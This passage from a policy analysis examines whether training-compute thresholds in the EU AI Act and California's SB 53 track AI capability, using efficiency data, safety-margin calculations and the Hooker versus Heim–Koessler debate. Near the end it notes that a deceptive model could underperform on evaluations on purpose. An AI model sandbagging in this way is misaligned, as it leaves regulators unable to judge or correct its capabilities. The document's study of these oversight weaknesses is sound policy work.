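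R1's $294,000 final-run figure, for example, leaves out DeepSeek's failed experiments. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It also tried and abandoned two other methods, rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search method like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo. A rival that reads DeepSeek's account can skip these experiments.

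This research can cost more than it saves on any single model. Suppose a company spends $900 million on research compute and finds a recipe with a compute multiplier of 3. A $100 million run now reaches the capability that used to take a $300 million run, which saves $200 million. The company needs five such runs to recover its research costs, or fewer if the runs are larger. A follower that copies the recipe gets the same saving on its first run. If only final runs are counted, the two companies look equally efficient, although the first spent ten times as much on its first model once research is included.

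If followers save on research, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused in its February report of collecting the most exchanges, fits this pattern. Zhipu AI does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends on Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, although this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies too limited to settle the question.

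Overall, Epoch AI thinks smaller developers probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage in compute, although it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough like reasoning models. A several-fold saving in the compute counted for the final training run is much more plausible, but it depends on access to the leaders' models and ideas.

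## Whether the differences are wide enough to make compute a poor proxy

Regulators can use training compute to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look or to predict how capable a particular model is. They can also test one developer's model and assume that other developers' runs of the same size are no more capable. Fairly large errors are acceptable in picking out models, because the closer look can correct them. Errors matter much more when regulators judge untested runs by size, because nobody checks the result.

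### The rules in December 2026

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model below that threshold can face the same duties if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as algorithmic improvements.

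Developers can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, the Commission considers both the original model's compute and the compute used for distilling when it decides whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

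California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 1e26 operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention compute used for a teacher model or for writing synthetic data. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

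Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, is above the European law's threshold and below the Californian law's. Grok 4, at an estimated 5e26 FLOP, is above both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below both by the usual count, although it scores within a point of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An international cap on training runs would depend on compute much more heavily than the two existing laws do. Those laws use compute to decide which models carry duties, but a cap would use it to limit what anyone can build, including in countries where inspectors can't examine the models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could verify treaties through AI chips, calls algorithmic progress the "most widely discussed structural threat" to governing AI through compute.

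### What an efficiency gap is worth on a test

In Denain's data, scores on GPQA Diamond rise about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP. Below that, most models did little or no better than random guessing. If a training recipe's compute multiplier raises scores as much as the same increase in compute would, a multiplier of M adds 12 × log10(M) points. A twofold gap between developers then corresponds to 12 × 0.30 ≈ 4 points, and a 40-fold gap to 12 × 1.60 ≈ 19 points.

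A gap of 4 points is hard to detect because Epoch AI's scores mostly have standard errors of 2 to 4 points. A gap of 19 points is about the difference between the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 33%, and Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51%. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, Denain found a steeper but noisier slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute. With that slope, the gaps of 4 and 19 points become about 5 and 27 points.

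Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, "with big error bars", that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about one standard deviation of human ability, the difference between an average person and someone who does better than about 84% of people. At that rate, a twofold gap would be worth about 0.3 standard deviations and a 40-fold gap about 1.6.

Actual scores show how poorly compute predicts a single model's capability. The table lists models from Epoch AI's data released between March and June 2024. The compute figure for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 is the least certain and could be off by a factor of ten.

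| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0e24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.3e24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | 2.1e24 | 35% |
| DBRX | Databricks | 2.6e24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 7.9e24 | 38% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 1.2e25 | 36% |

The two models with the least compute have the highest scores. DBRX and DeepSeek-V2 are the cleanest comparison because both are mixture-of-experts models with published counts and they came out six weeks apart. By Denain's slope, DBRX should have scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but it scored 12 points lower. This 17-point shortfall corresponds to a 26-fold difference in efficiency, though with chance errors in both scores, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

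The slope is uncertain because it comes from models with different developers, recipes and release dates. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 405B differ about fivefold in compute and scored 45% and 51%. That is only about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a twofold gap corresponds to about 3 points and a 40-fold gap to about 14.

Measured capability also depends on the test. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement arises because the models span several years and newer models score higher on almost any test. Among models released at about the same time, a high science score is therefore weaker evidence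 of skill in another area, such as hacking.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose that a training run of 1e27 FLOP produces a model with a dangerous capability. If the capability depends only on effective compute, another developer with a better recipe can reach it with less:

| Efficiency relative to the first recipe | Compute needed (FLOP) | Above the EU's 1e25? | Above California's 1e26? |
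|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e27 | yes | yes |
| 3 times | 3.3e26 | yes | yes |
| 10 times | 1e26 | yes | no, exactly at the line |
| 40 times | 2.5e25 | yes | no |

A government that wanted to prevent this capability could cap training runs at 1e26 FLOP, a tenth of the size that proved dangerous. This tenfold margin shrinks as training recipes improve. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, the margin lasts log(10) / log(r) years, which is about two years at threefold and one year at tenfold. That range fits developers who build their own recipes.

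That calculation assumes the other developers start out as efficient as the one that found the danger. If a rival's recipe is already three times as efficient, the margin shrinks to a factor of 3.3. That lasts about 13 months if efficiency triples each year, or six months if it rises tenfold. A rival that starts with a tenfold advantage could build the dangerous model within the cap on the day the cap takes effect.

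Some recipes have a multiplier that grows with the size of the run, so their advantage is smaller in smaller runs. A recipe that is ten times as efficient at 1e27 FLOP would be about eight times as efficient at 1e26 if its scaling curve were 10% steeper. But developers might differ more in a single dangerous skill, because a developer that wants one can specialise. The 809-model study found a much wider spread in efficiency on hard mathematics than on general knowledge, and training aimed at hacking might produce a similar spread.

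### Judging one developer's run by another's

A regulator that tests one model and finds it harmless might conclude that other models trained with the same compute are harmless too. How often this is wrong depends on how much efficiency varies between runs. The calculation below assumes that efficiency is log-normally distributed (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and that each run's efficiency is independent of the others.

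Mertens and colleagues measured a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On a bell curve, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is log10(41) / 2.56 = 0.63 powers of ten. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.89. To make up for having a tenth of the compute, one run would have to be at least 1 / 0.89 = 1.12 standard deviations more efficient than the other, and the chance of that is about 13%.

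The table repeats the calculation for other spreads. The typical gap is the ratio that half of all pairs exceed.

| Ratio of 90th to 10th percentile | Where the ratio comes from | Typical gap between two runs | Chance that a given run is at least 10 times as efficient as another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Assumed for leading developers | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| 27 | The 41-fold spread, corrected for threefold errors in compute | 3.4 | 10% |
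| 41 | Mertens and colleagues, general knowledge | 4.0 | 13% |
| 186 | Mertens and colleagues, hard mathematics | 7.0 | 21% |

The fivefold spread is an assumption, but it fits the closest comparisons available. In Magic's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2, which used similar compute, were within a factor of 1.7 of each other, close to the typical gap of 1.8 in the first row. The 41-fold spread includes small and specialised models, so it probably exaggerates the variation among large general-purpose models. With a 41-fold spread, roughly one run in eight would be at least ten times as efficient as the model the regulator tested, compared with one in 200 with a fivefold spread.

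The risk rises with the number of other runs. If the tested model has average efficiency and ten other developers train models of the same size, the chance that at least one of them is ten times as efficient is about 44% with the 41-fold spread and about 0.1% with the fivefold spread.

These figures assume that developers' efficiencies are independent and follow a bell curve, and neither assumption is quite right. Developers copy one another, which makes their efficiencies more alike than they would be if they were independent. But a breakthrough that one company finds early can put it far ahead for a few months, and a bell curve makes such leads too unlikely. Reasoning training gave its first adopters an advantage of about tenfold, a gap that would look almost impossible if the spread were fivefold.

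### The case against compute thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's two main reasons are that small models keep overtaking larger ones and that researchers can't reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale.

Hooker's evidence for the first part comes largely from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Over two years, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, with 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM, easily beat it.

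These comparisons use parameter counts, which can be a misleading guide to training compute. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, but Meta used nearly as much compute to train it, 7.2e23 FLOP compared with 8.1e23. The smaller models in Hooker's pairs also came out later, so part of their advantage comes from ordinary progress. The comparisons show that small models improve quickly, but not how much models with the same release date and compute differ, which is what matters for a threshold on training compute.

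The argument that compute predicts capability poorly is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a regulator cares about abilities such as writing malicious code, and many abilities improve irregularly as models grow. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models and extrapolate far beyond them. Hooker notes that none of the policies explained why it set its threshold at 1e25 or 1e26 operations. The now revoked American executive order on AI also set a threshold of 1e23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much compute but did not seem to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

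Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Hooker cites estimates that methods such as letting a model reason step by step, or choosing the best of several answers, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Training compute also doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from a more dangerous one without it.

Hooker also worries that the laws don't specify how to count operations, such as whether the total for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert or only the active ones. A simple solution is to count the operations that the chips actually perform, which includes the training of every expert but counts each one only for the tokens it receives. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters for every token would wrongly put it above the European threshold.

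Since July 2024, reasoning training and distillation have both loosened the link between compute and capability, as Hooker's essay suggested. Hooker also objected that the American threshold of 1e26 operations applied only to future models, because no released model had crossed it. Companies have since trained models that large, which weakens this objection.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

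In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend compute thresholds but accept much of the criticism. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute is only inexactly related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They therefore argue that compute should only be used to select models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should then determine which safety measures their developers must take.

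They mainly argue that the alternatives do this job worse. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and a company can deliberately do badly on them, whereas a developer that cuts compute loses some capability. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misrepresents how laws use thresholds. In the EU, crossing the threshold leads to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

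Other fields use similar filters. The EU's rules for online platforms require extra risk assessments from services with at least 45 million monthly users. Users are easy to count, and harm would matter most on the platforms with the most users, though a large user base doesn't mean that a platform is harmful.

The 809-model study allows a rough estimate of how well compute works as a filter when efficiency varies. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.95 orders of magnitude. The 41-fold spread in efficiency corresponds to 0.63. If compute and efficiency are independent, compute accounts for 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.63²), or about 70%, of the variation in effective compute. Among models whose compute falls within a single tenfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share drops to about 17%.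 With a fivefold spread in efficiency, these shares would be 92% and 53%.

Training compute can therefore distinguish a small company's model from a leading one quite reliably, but it is a weak guide to which of two leading models is more capable. This supports Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter, and Hooker's objection to using it to rank models near the threshold. The claim that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier would strengthen the case for filtering, but it relies on doubtful compute figures.

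Heim and Koessler were less accurate about how the link between compute and capability would change. They expected any weakening to be gradual, and they recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They suggested that regulators include a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future improvements in post-training. Reasoning models appeared within months. Epoch AI estimates that the new training techniques were worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which would use up the whole buffer at once.

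Their defence also treats efficiency as improving across the whole field over time, but companies differ in efficiency at any given time too. A threshold that is right for the average training recipe will miss a model made with an unusually good one. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest example.

The 2025 essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers takes a middle position, suggesting that regulators use compute to identify models worth examining and not to predict exactly how capable they are. The most advanced capabilities will probably keep coming from the companies that spend most on compute. But if the compute that regulators count accounts for a shrinking share of what makes models capable, it could eventually fail even to identify the leading models. Tools add to the problem, since a model that can run code or search the web may do much better with no extra training.

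The 2026 results suggest that the filter still catches the very best models, as far as outsiders can tell, but misses models only slightly behind them. The US government's testers put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and its estimated training compute is just below 1e25 FLOP. If the law is meant to warn early of capabilities that no model has had before, missing V4-Pro matters little, because regulators would already have seen similar models from larger companies. If the aim is to control every model with a given dangerous capability, an eight-month delay offers little protection, especially when anyone can download the model.

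### Updating the threshold

Both laws provide for updates. The Commission can change the European threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. During a year's delay in the Legislature, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by another factor of three to ten.

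A compute threshold has to fall as training recipes improve if it is to keep covering models of the same capability. A threshold of 1e25 FLOP would need to drop to about 1.1e24 after two years of threefold progress a year, or to 1e23 after two years of tenfold progress a year. The Commission already uses 1e23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Heim and Koessler point out that better recipes also let more small companies and universities build models above any given level of capability. That is a reason to raise the threshold, because regulators would otherwise have to supervise many more developers.

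The number of covered models is growing even with the thresholds unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP and 81 above 1e26 by the end of 2028.

The wording of both laws points towards raising the threshold. California's annual review is supposed to keep the definition focused on frontier models, and the EU's updates are supposed to reflect the state of the art. If the threshold rises as the largest runs grow, efficient models from smaller companies would fall further below it. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

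An automatic rule would avoid the delays. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If that run is Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5e25, and Llama 3.1 405B and all of DeepSeek's models would fall below it. Hooker prefers to examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This keeps the workload predictable and can include efficient models. However, regulators would need reliable capability scores for every model to decide which to examine, and the ranking would change with the choice of tests.

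Any update also moves the threshold for every developer at once, so it can correct for progress across the field but not for differences between companies. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers add that updates would be enough if pre-training were the only thing improving. They doubt that updating a single threshold can keep up when companies also change how they divide compute between kinds of training.

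### Wider margins and thresholds on the developer

A wider margin helps with differences between developers. With the 41-fold spread, the chance that one run is at least ten times as efficient as another is 13%, but the chance of a hundredfold advantage is only about 1%. A wider margin also requires more supervision, since lowering a threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 would roughly double the number of covered models in the 2028 projection. That seems a reasonable burden if crossing the threshold only means notifying a regulator, but a much heavier one if it means a full set of safety tests. For a cap on training, a wider margin would also prevent many harmless projects.

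Legislators can attach duties to companies as well as to models. SB 53 does this with its $500 million revenue test. The test spares small companies but doesn't address efficient training recipes, because the law's frontier rules apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 1e26 operations. A rich company that builds a highly capable model with 9e25 operations has no duties under those rules.

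A rule could instead cover companies by their total spending on research compute. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs, so making one run more efficient would do little to reduce the total. GPT-5 would have fallen under such a rule whether or not its final run was larger than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers also suggest regulating organisations, to avoid disputes about which operations count as training. But a company that copies its rivals' methods or distils their models can get close to their capabilities with a much smaller research budget, so a spending threshold would miss many of the same developers as a compute threshold.

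### Evaluations alongside compute

Evaluations can identify an efficient model whatever its compute, and European law already allows regulation on that basis. The Commission can apply the duties to a model below 1e25 FLOP because of its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. California's law has no such provision. The Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents.

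Public benchmarks would be a cheap way to choose which models to examine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about a quarter of the training compute set by the European threshold, but its July 2026 revision scores four points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. A regulator would notice the model immediately by following the index, but not by following compute alone. General scores are too imprecise to show whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, but the regulator could use them to decide which models need more specific tests.

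Testing also has weaknesses. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt or more fine-tuning might bring it out. Heim and Koessler also warn that companies could choose favourable tests and that a deceptive model could underperform on purpose.

Timing is the larger difficulty. Compute is known before training starts, and a government can ask for security measures during the run. Evaluations come later, and if a developer below the threshold publishes its model's parameters without notice, the regulator can't test the model until after other people have copied it.
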